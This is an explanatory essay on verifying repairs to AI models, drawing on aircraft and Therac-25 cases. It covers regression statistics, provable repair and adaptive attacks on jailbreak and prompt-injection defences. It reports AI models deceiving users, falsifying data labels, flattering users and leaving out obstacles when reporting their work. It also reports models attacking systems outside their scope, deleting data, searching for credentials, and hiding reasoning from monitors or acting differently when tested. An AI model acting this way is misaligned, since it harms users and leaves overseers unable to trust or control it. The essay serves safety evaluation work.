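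The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Boeing's changes took more than 100,000 hours of preparing tests, running them and analysing the results. Ray Conner, who ran Boeing's airliner business, said the enclosure left "no possibility of fire". The hours worked don't show whether he was right. To judge his claim, an outsider would want to know how many batteries Boeing had made fail inside the enclosure, how severe the failures were and whether anything escaped. Anthropic likewise gave its figure of 99 per cent for Fable 5 without saying how many trials it was based on.

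Those details mattered because Boeing's earlier analysis of the battery had been badly wrong. The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) reports that Boeing had predicted a cell would vent (release gas or fluid) about once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries did so before the fleet had flown 52,000 hours. At the predicted rate, the expected number of such events in that time was 0.0052. If failures were independent, the chance of two or more was about half the square of that, or 1 in 74,000. It is much more likely that the prediction was wrong than that Boeing was this unlucky.

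The NTSB found that GS Yuasa, which made the batteries, hadn't tested them under the most severe conditions they could face in service, and that the battery it tested differed from the final design. It also found that Boeing's analysis had ignored the possibility that a short circuit inside one cell could make the others fail. So the original tests were poor evidence about the batteries in the aircraft, though they may have been accurate about the battery tested.

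Even after the aircraft returned to service, inspection couldn't establish whether a battery cell was sound. NTSB investigators who visited the factory saw welding that produced stray debris. They also found that the inspection of finished cells couldn't reliably detect debris or wrinkles, either of which could lead to a short circuit. An inspector can't just look for these defects, as they could for a missing bolt, because they are sealed inside the cell.

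The NTSB attributed the Boston fire to a short circuit inside a cell. It also blamed Boeing for failing to design against the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for missing this, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Litium battery thermal event Incident Boeing 787-8 Dreamliner JA829J*. These findings support the decision to add containment, though they don't establish what started the short circuit. Los Angeles Times' *Probe blames Boeing and FAA for 787 Dreamliner battery fire* (2014) quotes someone who thought some people would feel more comfortable with "a proper root cause analysis". The complaint is fair, but it applies more to the claim that cells would fail less often than to the claim that the containment box would hold.

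Less than a year later, on 14 January 2014, the main battery of a Japan Airlines 787 failed while the aircraft was parked at a gate, an event also noted in *B788, Boston MA USA, 2013*. One of the eight cells vented, the other seven did not, and the smoke left the aircraft. The new design had not prevented the cell from failing, but the FAA had claimed only that it would make failures less likely. It did limit the damage, which was the main purpose of the other two layers. The protection worked in a real, unplanned failure, but one event on the ground isn't much evidence about a fire at altitude or a failure that spreads to all eight cells.

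### The Comet, which returned with the wrong repair

Sixty years earlier, another airliner, the de Havilland Comet, had gone back into service before anyone knew what was wrong with it. On 10 January 1954 a Comet, the first type of jet airliner, broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board, and the airline BOAC stopped flying its Comets. With much of the wreckage on the seabed, engineers listed possible causes, fire seeming the most likely, and made dozens of modifications to address them. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a second Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

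Like Boeing in 2013, the Comet's engineers had tried to cover every cause they could think of. But Boeing knew where a battery fire would be, so it had also built a barrier that would work whatever started the fire. Nobody knew where the Comet had failed, and extra protection against an engine fire was useless if the cabin was splitting open. The flight tests before the aircraft's return couldn't reveal the mistake either, because a modified Comet flew normally, as the lost ones had until they broke up.

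The answer came from a test at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough. Engineers lowered the fuselage of another Comet into a large tank, with its wings sticking out, and filled the cabin and the tank with water. They then simulated one flight after another by pumping more water into the cabin to raise the pressure while hydraulic jacks bent the wings. Because water hardly compresses, the cabin would split without exploding when it gave way, and the engineers could see where the crack had begun.

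That aircraft had already made 1,221 pressurised flights. After 1,836 more simulated flights, the cabin failed at the corner of a window. The cause was metal fatigue, in which repeated loads make a crack grow even though no single load is large enough to break the metal. The tank test showed only that a Comet could fail this way, but the wreckage recovered near Elba showed that the first Comet to crash had failed at an opening in its cabin roof. The court of inquiry under Lord Cohen, which reported in 1955, concluded that fatigue had destroyed it. The court had less evidence for the second Comet, whose wreckage lay in much deeper water, but thought the same explanation likely.

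De Havilland had already tested a section of the cabin for fatigue, and it lasted for about 16,000 pressure cycles. The aircraft lost near Elba had made 1,290 pressurised flights, and the one lost near Naples had made 900. But the company had earlier used the same section to test the cabin's strength at well above normal pressure. That overload had slightly stretched the metal around the windows, which made the section more resistant to fatigue than the cabins in service, although it looked the same. De Havilland had no obvious reason to suspect this, so its error was different in kind from using a battery of the wrong design.

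### Two repairs to software

Software is a closer comparison for AI than metal is. The 737-9 belongs to the Boeing 737 MAX family, which regulators had already grounded in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. In both crashes, a sensor falsely indicated that the nose was too high, and a software system called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA had airlines add a warning to the flight manual, with instructions for pilots on how to stop the nose from being pushed down. The second crash came four months after the warning. The warning was accurate, but it left the software unchanged and depended on pilots recognising the problem in time.

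For the later repair, Boeing changed each step of the sequence that had led to the crashes. The new software compares two sensors and switches MCAS off if they disagree too much. MCAS now acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and it can't push the nose down harder than a pilot can counteract by pulling back on the control column. Because investigators knew the sequence, testers could feed the new software a false sensor reading and see whether each change worked.

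In simulator tests in June 2019, FAA pilots also found a problem outside that sequence. A fault in a flight control computer could move the tail's control surfaces in a way that took too long to correct. Boeing then changed the software again so that the aircraft's two flight control computers checked each other, and FAA pilots flight-tested the revised system in the summer of 2020. If the FAA had tested only the sequence behind the two crashes, the aircraft might have returned to service with another dangerous fault.

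The FAA let the aircraft return in November 2020 under airworthiness directive 2020-24-02. Airlines had to install the new flight control software, add an alert for disagreement between the sensors, separate some wiring and revise pilot procedures. They also had to test the sensors on each aircraft and fly it once before returning it to service. Approving the software once wasn't enough, because installing it on an aircraft didn't show that the aircraft's sensors worked.

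The maker of the Therac-25, a 1980s radiotherapy machine, had much more trouble finding the fault. The machine could deliver either a weak electron beam or X-rays, which it made by firing a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. A rotating turntable put the right equipment in the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a massive overdose. Earlier machines had mechanical and electrical interlocks that stopped the beam when the settings were unsafe. The Therac-25 left much of that job to software.

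*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces six overdoses from a radiotherapy machine between June 1985 and January 1987. After one in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), couldn't reproduce the failure. It suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position, so it changed how the machine read that position. It then claimed that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, later reported a patient's injury, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused it.

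The claimed improvement was an estimate of how much the change would reduce one suspected hazard. Even if AECL had calculated it correctly, it did not cover faults elsewhere. Two more patients received overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. The hospital's physicist and an operator found they could reproduce the failure by entering a treatment as X-rays and then quickly correcting it to electrons. If the operator finished the correction within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, the software could miss it. AECL's engineers had failed to reproduce the failure partly because they typed too slowly.

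While it worked on a software repair, AECL told hospitals to disable the key that let operators move back and edit the treatment, which was a reasonable stopgap against the Tyler failure. In January 1987, another patient in Yakima received an overdose because of a different software error. The program used a counter to decide whether to check the turntable, and on every 256th pass the counter returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If an operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place. Engineers had confidently identified one fault by reproducing the failure in Tyler, but they couldn't show that way that no others remained.

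The final set of repairs, in 1987, included hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software. According to Leveson and Turner, the software on an older model, the Therac-20, contained the error found in Tyler, but hardware interlocks stopped the error from causing an overdose, and it usually just blew a fuse. This strongly supports the hardware repair, because the same error had occurred on machines with and without interlocks. As with the 787 enclosure, engineers could test the protection without first finding every way the software might go wrong.

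### What an inspector of an AI model would have to work with

The door plug inspection was conclusive largely because investigators knew how the plug had come off. The causes of some AI failures can also be identified. When an agent escapes through a flaw in a network service, engineers can find the flaw, correct it and send the same traffic again. But when a model deceives its users, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, the developer may have several plausible explanations and no way to choose between them. The developer can make a change for each one, as the engineers did for the Comet. The changes may work, but making several is not evidence that any of them addressed the real cause.

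To verify a repair, an inspector must be able to examine the part as well as know how it failed. In one sense an AI model is easier to examine than a sealed battery cell, because its developer can read every weight without damaging anything. But nobody knows what values the weights of an honest model should have. The FAA could compare a door plug with an approved drawing, and researchers who study the insides of models can't yet supply an equivalent for the weights.

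AI models are easier to copy exactly than aircraft. Mechanics had to inspect 171 aircraft one by one because the factory might have made a mistake on any of them. A computer can quickly confirm that copies of a model's weights are identical by comparing a short digital fingerprint of each file. Whatever a test establishes about one copy then applies to the others, and a thousand teams can each start from the same model. Testing also doesn't wear out the weights, as it wore out Farnborough's Comet. Developers needn't worry that earlier tests have toughened a model, provided that nobody trains it between tests.

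This advantage doesn't extend to the filter and settings around the weights. Similarly, an aircraft with good flight control software can still have a bad sensor. Exact copying also spreads faults. The 737-900ER and the 737-9 have the same door plug design, so the FAA urged 737-900ER operators to check their bolts too. Likewise, a fault in the weights of Fable 5 would be a reason to check its sibling Mythos 5, even if nobody had reported a problem with Mythos 5.

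AI differs most from these machines in what happens after the repair. People who want a jailbreak can study the new safeguard and look for a way around it, whereas metal fatigue doesn't adapt when an engineer strengthens a window. An inspection result for a door plug stays valid until someone opens the plug or something wears, but a test result for a jailbreak patch can become outdated when someone thinks of a new attack, even if the developer has changed nothing.

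Failures that no attacker provokes are closer to the mechanical cases, because nobody is adapting to the repair. But unlike a door plug, a model might behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, even when the testers use an exact copy of its weights and reproduce all the settings.

Containment is therefore attractive for AI, as it was for the 787, because the developer doesn't have to find the cause of the failure. It suits some failures better than others. A steel box can hold a fire without distinguishing between kinds of heat, but a chatbot has to let its answers out to be useful, so a filter has to separate dangerous answers from safe ones and can misclassify them. Cutting off a training environment from the internet, as OpenAI did in 2026, is much closer to Boeing's enclosure. Testers can try to get out of the environment and record whether they succeed, without knowing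 why a model would try.

Engineers can estimate the most heat that eight cells could release in a battery fire and build the enclosure to withstand more. But nobody has a comparable upper limit for the routes a capable agent might find through a network. If today's best model fails to escape, that is only weak evidence that the stronger model the developer trains next in the same environment would also fail.

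## Regression testing and what a passed test can prove

Since inspectors can't see a repair in a model's weights, most evidence about a repaired model comes from running it. A regression test is one that testers repeat after a change to see whether an old failure has returned or something that worked has broken. How much a passed test proves depends on how many times the testers ran it, where they got their prompts and what the old version did on the same prompts.

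### What a clean run of tests supports

Suppose testers send a repaired model 300 prompts and see no failures. The model may never fail, or it may fail so rarely that the testers missed it by luck. To find out how much luck is plausible, let p be the chance of a failure on any one test. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

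(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is at most 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence.

If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent. At the same confidence level, 20 clean tests are compatible with a failure rate as high as 14 per cent, and a claim that the model fails less than once in a million times requires about 3 million clean tests.

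The 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a clean run would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean that the model has a 95 per cent chance of being fixed. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad repair will pass by chance. Suppose a developer makes 20 repairs, each of which leaves a failure rate of 1 per cent, and runs 300 new tests on each. The chance that at least one of them passes is about 63 per cent. A reviewer should therefore ask how many earlier repairs failed before this one passed.

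A clean run also proves little if the original failure was rare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test report released with the model, reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task set by Apollo Research. At that rate, testers who stopped after 300 runs would have had a 60 per cent chance of seeing no falsified labels.

The same arithmetic helps an attacker. If a jailbreak works 1 per cent of the time, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the attacker has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. With 300 attempts, that chance rises to 95 per cent. A block rate of over 99 per cent, like the one reported for Fable 5, may therefore give much less protection against repeated attempts than against a single one.

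Some testers now report results for repeated attempts. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, tested Astra against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5 per cent, compared with 27 per cent against Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Astra's 8.5 per cent would correspond to about 0.6 per cent per attempt. Some scenarios are probably much easier to attack than others, but reporting only single attempts would still have made Astra look much safer.

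### Where the rule of three breaks down

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent. Sending one prompt 300 times reveals a lot about that prompt but almost nothing about others. Using 300 prompts generated from one template is better, but they may all pass or fail together, so they can count as far fewer than 300 independent tests.

The rule also assumes that the test prompts have the same mix of requests as real use. If testers write careful English and users write hurriedly in many languages, the bound applies only to prompts like the testers'.

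Neither assumption holds when someone is attacking the model. Ordinary users might enter a certain prompt once in a billion requests, so no practical random sample would contain it. But an attacker who finds that prompt can keep using it, and if the model fails on it every time, the failure rate for that attacker is 100 per cent. The attacker also learns from each refusal and changes the next attempt. The rule of three is therefore reasonable for failures that nobody deliberately provokes, such as bad advice about cleaning products. For jailbreaks, 300 failed attempts are mainly evidence about the methods the testers tried.

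Even without an attacker, some safety targets are too strict to verify by testing. Littlewood and Strigini examined this problem in their 1993 paper *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Regulators wanted the most critical aircraft systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years.

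Littlewood and Strigini also asked how well a test without failures predicts later operation. If people start with no opinion about the failure rate, and the system then runs for t hours without failing, its chance of running for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). That chance is one half when s equals t, and about one in a thousand when the system will be in use for a thousand times as long as the test. Somebody with good reasons to think the system is sound would be more optimistic, but much of that confidence would come from those reasons and not from the test.

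Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program and multiplying the small chances that each one fails. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and showing that would itself take an impossible amount of testing. The same objection applies to layers of AI safeguards. If a filter misses 1 per cent of harmful requests and the model answers 1 per cent of them, the combined rate is one in 10,000 only if the two fail independently, and a cleverly disguised request may well fool both.

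Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the best-known modern version of this argument in *Driving to Safety*, which is about automated cars. They started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. By the rule of three, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were somewhat better than human drivers would take billions of miles.

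Language models are easier to test at this scale because developers can run thousands of copies at once and a conversation takes seconds, so three million tests of a chatbot are affordable. But chatbots are also used far more. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of prompts, while models in use handle billions a day. A failure rate of one in a million would mean a thousand failures for every billion requests. The answers also need grading. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand, three million tests will produce about 3,000 false alarms, and people will have to read every flagged answer to find out whether any is a real failure.

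### Forecasting failures that testers haven't seen

Testers can learn more from a small sample if they don't score each prompt as simply pass or fail. A model that refuses a prompt once might answer it on another try. Jones and colleagues measured the chance that a model answers a given prompt, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. This probability is tiny for most prompts, and much of the danger comes from the few prompts where it is highest.

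One method uses a test set to forecast the highest elicitation probability, the chance that a prompt produces the failure, in a much bigger sample of prompts. It estimates this probability, p, for every prompt in the test set and converts it into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. It then plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, predicts that these points will lie close to a straight line under fairly general conditions. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst prompt among, say, 90,000.

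The researchers tried this on two Claude models and the base models behind them, with prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. With 900 test prompts, 86 per cent of their forecasts for 90,000 prompts were within a factor of ten of the truth. In their main experiment on the worst prompt, the share was 72 per cent across all combinations of sizes and models. Some misses were so large that the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the danger 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

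A forecast that is often wrong by a factor of ten can still be useful, because the alternative, a bound from the rule of three, can be wrong by much more. The forecast also lets reviewers compare the old and repaired versions when both refuse all 1,000 test prompts and a simple count can't separate them. A hundredfold fall in the largest elicitation probabilities would show that the repair had some effect.

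But the method still depends on test prompts resembling real ones, and the simulated attackers in these experiments didn't adapt. To save computing time, the researchers mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is only a stand-in for useful instructions. The models date from 2024, so someone should repeat the work on newer ones before a regulator relies on it.

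Testers can also search for rare failures deliberately. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic transcripts in which a given model shows a given unwanted behaviour, such as swearing or switching language. None of the training methods from earlier work beat a simple baseline: run the model until it has shown the behaviour often enough by chance, then fine-tune a copy on those examples. If the behaviour occurs once in a million runs, each example takes a million runs on average. The baseline therefore needs the most computation when the failure is rarest, which is when testers most need help finding it.

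### How to build a regression test

Testing a repair starts with replaying the failure that caused the halt. This requires a record of the conversation and of the exact weights, filter, instructions and settings in use at the time. For an agent, the record must also include the state of the machines it worked on and the results its tools returned.

Testers should run the old version first. If it doesn't fail again, they haven't reproduced the conditions of the failure, and a pass by the new version is no evidence that the repair worked. The maker of the Therac-25 had this problem when it couldn't reproduce the Hamilton overdose. If the old version fails in 40 of 100 runs and the new one in none, the repair has clearly changed something. If the old version fails in only one of 100, the new one would have about a 37 per cent chance of passing all 100 runs even if the repair did nothing.

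A regression test must compare the repaired model with the exact version that failed. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, and that readers shouldn't compare scores across its system cards because the graders, data and policies change. Anyone verifying a repair therefore needs a saved copy of the halted model and must test both versions at the same time with the same grader.

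The next step is to generate variants, both harmful and harmless, as *PatchBench* did. Some variants must be withheld from the developer until the repair is finished, because a model trained on a prompt may pass by having learned that prompt. To guard against this with Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking model that had supplied no training data, and wrote several of its tests of behaviour after training had ended.

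A test set built from an old version's failures favours the new version. OpenAI's attacking models wrote the jailbreak prompts to beat earlier models, so the company expected the earlier models to score badly on them. If the new model has as many weaknesses as the old one, but in different places, it will pass most of the tests the old model failed and look much better, although an attacker starting afresh would find it no harder to beat. To correct for this, testers need to attack both versions with new methods and give each the same time and effort. OpenAI ran new rounds of automated attacks on Astra, which provide better evidence than the old prompts alone.

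Testers must then decide how to divide their runs between repeating prompts and adding new ones. Repeating a prompt reveals failures that happen only some of the time, while new prompts reveal failures that the existing ones don't trigger. Running 300 prompts ten times each gives 3,000 runs, but for a claim about prompts in general they count as something closer to 300 tests. Larsen found that many refusals changed from one run to the next, which is a reason to repeat at least the prompts closest to the original failure.

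### Right answers that become wrong

The last step is to compare the two versions case by case, because an average can hide a lot of damage. Suppose a developer tests both versions on 1,000 cases, and accuracy rises from 90 to 92 per cent. The new version gets 20 more cases right. That is compatible with very different results for the people who relied on the old one:

| | Least damage | Most damage |
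|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 900 | 820 |
| Right before, wrong after | 0 | 80 |
| Wrong before, right after | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong before and after | 80 | 0 |

Researchers call the cases in the second row negative flips. The new version makes 80 mistakes in all, so there can be at most 80 negative flips, which would happen if the old version got all of those cases right. If those 80 cases include the warnings about mixing cleaning products, the repaired model may be more dangerous than the one it replaces, despite its better score.

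*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that flip from right to wrong, which is 8 per cent in the worst case above. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by the cases that the old model got right, which gives 8.9 per cent for the same result. Readers comparing published rates need to check which definition the researchers used. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds an often more revealing measure, the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips, which would be 100 per cent in this case.

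The early studies of these flips are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were much weaker. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found flips throughout its tests of text classifiers, even after the slightest changes in training. *MUSCLE* (2024) examined updates of small language models, such as Llama 1 to Llama 2, and found negative flip rates that sometimes exceeded 60 per cent. That figure probably exaggerates the harm, because the researchers used a continuous score for tasks such as summarising a dialogue, so a slightly worse summary could count as a flip.

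*MUSCLE* also found more negative flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. This may well matter for repairs, since a patch is usually meant to change one behaviour without changing overall ability. The researchers trained an add-on for the updated model that reduced the flips while keeping most of the gain in accuracy.

Developers could do much less testing if they could predict which cases will flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested whether signals available while a model answers can improve such predictions across three families of tasks, and found none that worked everywhere. For now, rerunning the old cases is the reliable way to learn whether a repair broke something.

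Some apparent flips are only noise. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of getting each of 1,000 cases right and testers run it twice, about 90 cases will go from right to wrong, though nobody has changed the model. The 2026 study limited this noise by running both versions at temperature zero, but users rarely run models at that setting. A simpler check is to compare two runs of the old version first, then see whether the repair produces more flips than that.

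Regression testing can't detect problems that the test set doesn't cover, as OpenAI learned in 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users.

### How GPT-6 Astra did on tests built from earlier failures

Astra's system card describes one of the most detailed current examples of testing against a known failure. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a test modelled on the conditions of the incident. It used the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model must capture a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI then planted a second flag in the systems around the exercise, which the model was not supposed to access but could break into with some effort. A well-behaved model should leave the second flag alone, however often it fails to capture the first.

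Without its usual safeguards and with maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4 per cent of runs, while Astra did so in none. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reports 48 per cent for Sol and again zero for Astra on a test it describes in similar terms. Different settings may explain the lower figure for Sol.

This is good evidence in one respect, because the old model failed more than half the time, so the test could detect the problem. OpenAI also didn't build training exercises to match the test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra solved the real problem in 1.3 per cent of runs, so there must have been at least 75 runs. With no failures in that many, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 4 per cent or lower. The bound applies only to tasks like these. In September, OpenAI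 added a note to the card saying that the test covers two planted services in unusually difficult exercises, and that a zero there doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

To test more broadly, OpenAI simulated ordinary work using 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Sol and Astra each produced a new last turn for every conversation, while another model simulated the tools and could run code in a copy of the workspace. An automatic monitor graded how serious any misbehaviour was. It flagged Astra 34 times for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, and Sol 73 times. If the two models were equally prone to it, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times.

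Both models worked on the same tasks, which came from real use, so this is close to the kind of comparison a reviewer of a repair should want. It also showed that Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials, a difference that could not be seen from the total alone.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and in OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the fall in flags might therefore reflect behaviour that had become harder to detect. The tasks also came from OpenAI's own engineers, whose requests differ from the public's.

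The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on a different version of the same problem and got the opposite ranking. It also based its test on real incidents, in which AI agents had attacked software outside the scope of their exercises. In the simulation, a model is working on a difficult security task after its earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on simulated software outside the scope of the task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

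Both results can be right. The temptation in OpenAI's test was a planted service next to the exercise, while in AISI's it was software that seemed to belong to strangers. Training that discouraged one kind of shortcut may not have carried over to the other. Some of the gap may also reflect ability, since AISI counted completed attacks and Sol may have been less able to finish one. AISI's main reservation is that the models may have noticed the setting was simulated and behaved differently because of it. Still, someone who had seen only OpenAI's result of zero would have wrongly expected Astra to do better than Sol in AISI's simulation.

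AISI also found that the wording of the instructions made a large difference. In runs that OpenAI's card describes, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 (12 per cent) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they ruled it out more explicitly. A developer could therefore report either a poor result or a good one for the same weights, depending on which wording it tested. Even two failures in 500 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3 per cent.

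AISI concluded that information from earlier incidents is valuable for testing, but that a full assessment also requires finding failures no earlier model has shown. It calls this an urgent and open question, and regression tests can't resolve it.

Regression tests can reveal where a new model does worse than an earlier one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November in place of the cancelled GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 partly because it fell short on honest reporting, and GPT-6.2 also seems to be worse than GPT-6 Astra in this respect.

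In the same card, OpenAI reports that the model's resistance to jailbreaks had got worse, so it adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. The tests caught the problem and the company disclosed it, which is how testing should work. But the adjustment was itself a patch, and would need its own test to check whether the model now refuses harmless requests.

### Repairs that come with a proof

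Provable repair can sometimes avoid the uncertainty of testing. An algorithm changes a neural network's weights and guarantees that the new network gives acceptable outputs on certain inputs. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes the basic form, in which the user lists some inputs and, for each one, writes inequalities that the network's output must satisfy. For example, the score for "harmful" must be higher than the score for "harmless".

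Repair is difficult because changing a weight early in a network can affect later layers in complicated ways. The method avoids this by splitting the network into two linked copies. One copy keeps the original weights and determines which units switch on for each input, while the other computes the output. If the repair changes only one layer of the second copy, the output changes in direct proportion to the changes in its weights, so each requirement becomes a linear inequality in those changes. Linear programming then finds the smallest change that meets every requirement, or proves that no repair of that layer can.

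This guarantee covers only the listed inputs. If the list has 300 prompts, the repaired network is certain to handle those 300 correctly, but it could still fail on any other prompt. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) goes further for networks whose inputs fall into regions, with the output following a single linear formula in each region. The method adds a small patch network that corrects a whole faulty region and whose effect fades quickly to zero outside it. The researchers prove that, with the right setting, the patch doesn't turn any correct region into an incorrect one, which no amount of ordinary testing can prove.

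Size has been the main obstacle to provable repair. *WARP* (2026) explains that earlier provable methods for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, changed only the final layer of text classifiers. That layer has one row of weights per category, and standard tests have two to five categories, so these methods could adjust at most 3,840 weights in a model with an internal width of 768, a common size. Methods that could change inner layers had worked only on small networks of a simpler type.

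*WARP* extends the guarantee to inner layers of transformers. It treats the repair as a problem with a single lowest point, which a computer can find reliably, and requires the right answer to win by a set margin on every listed example. The paper also reports that when an earlier approach fine-tuned a transformer and then used a solver to enforce the guarantee, the solver step destroyed what the model had learned about similar cases from fine-tuning. A developer who insists on certainty about the reported prompts can therefore get a worse repair for variants of those prompts.

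As of 2026, this is still far from proving that a chatbot with billions of weights is fixed. A user can state the right answer for a text classifier as an inequality because the classifier gives one of a few labels. But a chatbot writes hundreds of words, each of which depends on those before it, and nobody has a formula that separates a harmful recipe from a chemistry lesson.

Safety classifiers are more promising candidates for proof, because they sort text into a few categories and are smaller than the models they protect. A developer might one day prove that its filter blocks every prompt in the report that led to a halt. But the proof would no longer apply if an attacker changed a word in a prompt.

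## Jailbreak patches under later attack

After a developer releases a jailbreak patch, attackers can design new attacks to get around it, known as adaptive attacks. Many safeguards have passed their developers' tests and then failed against such attacks.

Researchers saw this earlier with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Someone can alter a picture, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the program mislabel it. Several teams published defences at leading conferences, but other researchers, including Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020), soon broke them. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rapid Response* that the attacks that beat new defences often already existed and needed only proper tuning. The defences' makers could therefore have found many of the weaknesses themselves.

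### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that defences for language models have the same problem. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection (instructions hidden in what an agent reads). Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. But developers typically test such defences on a fixed list of old attack prompts, or with a general-purpose attack program that has little computing power and isn't adapted to the defence.

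For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences. These are the results of the automated attacks:

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% each |
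| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| | MELON | 95% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2 per cent success rate for a standard set of attacks. When Nasr and colleagues tried the fixed attacks from the same set on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, as few as 1 per cent worked. These low figures may well have been accurate for old attacks, but they did not predict how the defences would perform against new ones.

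An attack program given no information about MELON succeeded 76 per cent of the time, and one given full details of how it worked succeeded 95 per cent of the time. This suggests that knowing the design helps an attacker, but keeping it secret would not have protected MELON.

Human attackers succeeded more often than an automated search on the defences and scenarios where Nasr and colleagues compared the two. The automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while the human competitors, taken together, succeeded in all of them. A developer who tests a patch only with automated attacks may therefore miss failures that people would find.

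Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail, without trying to measure how much effort that took, so their results don't show that every filter is worthless. Their program for attacking filters also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an ordinary user would rarely see. They think filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, but their attacks still got through when they combined several filters.

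### What a fair test requires

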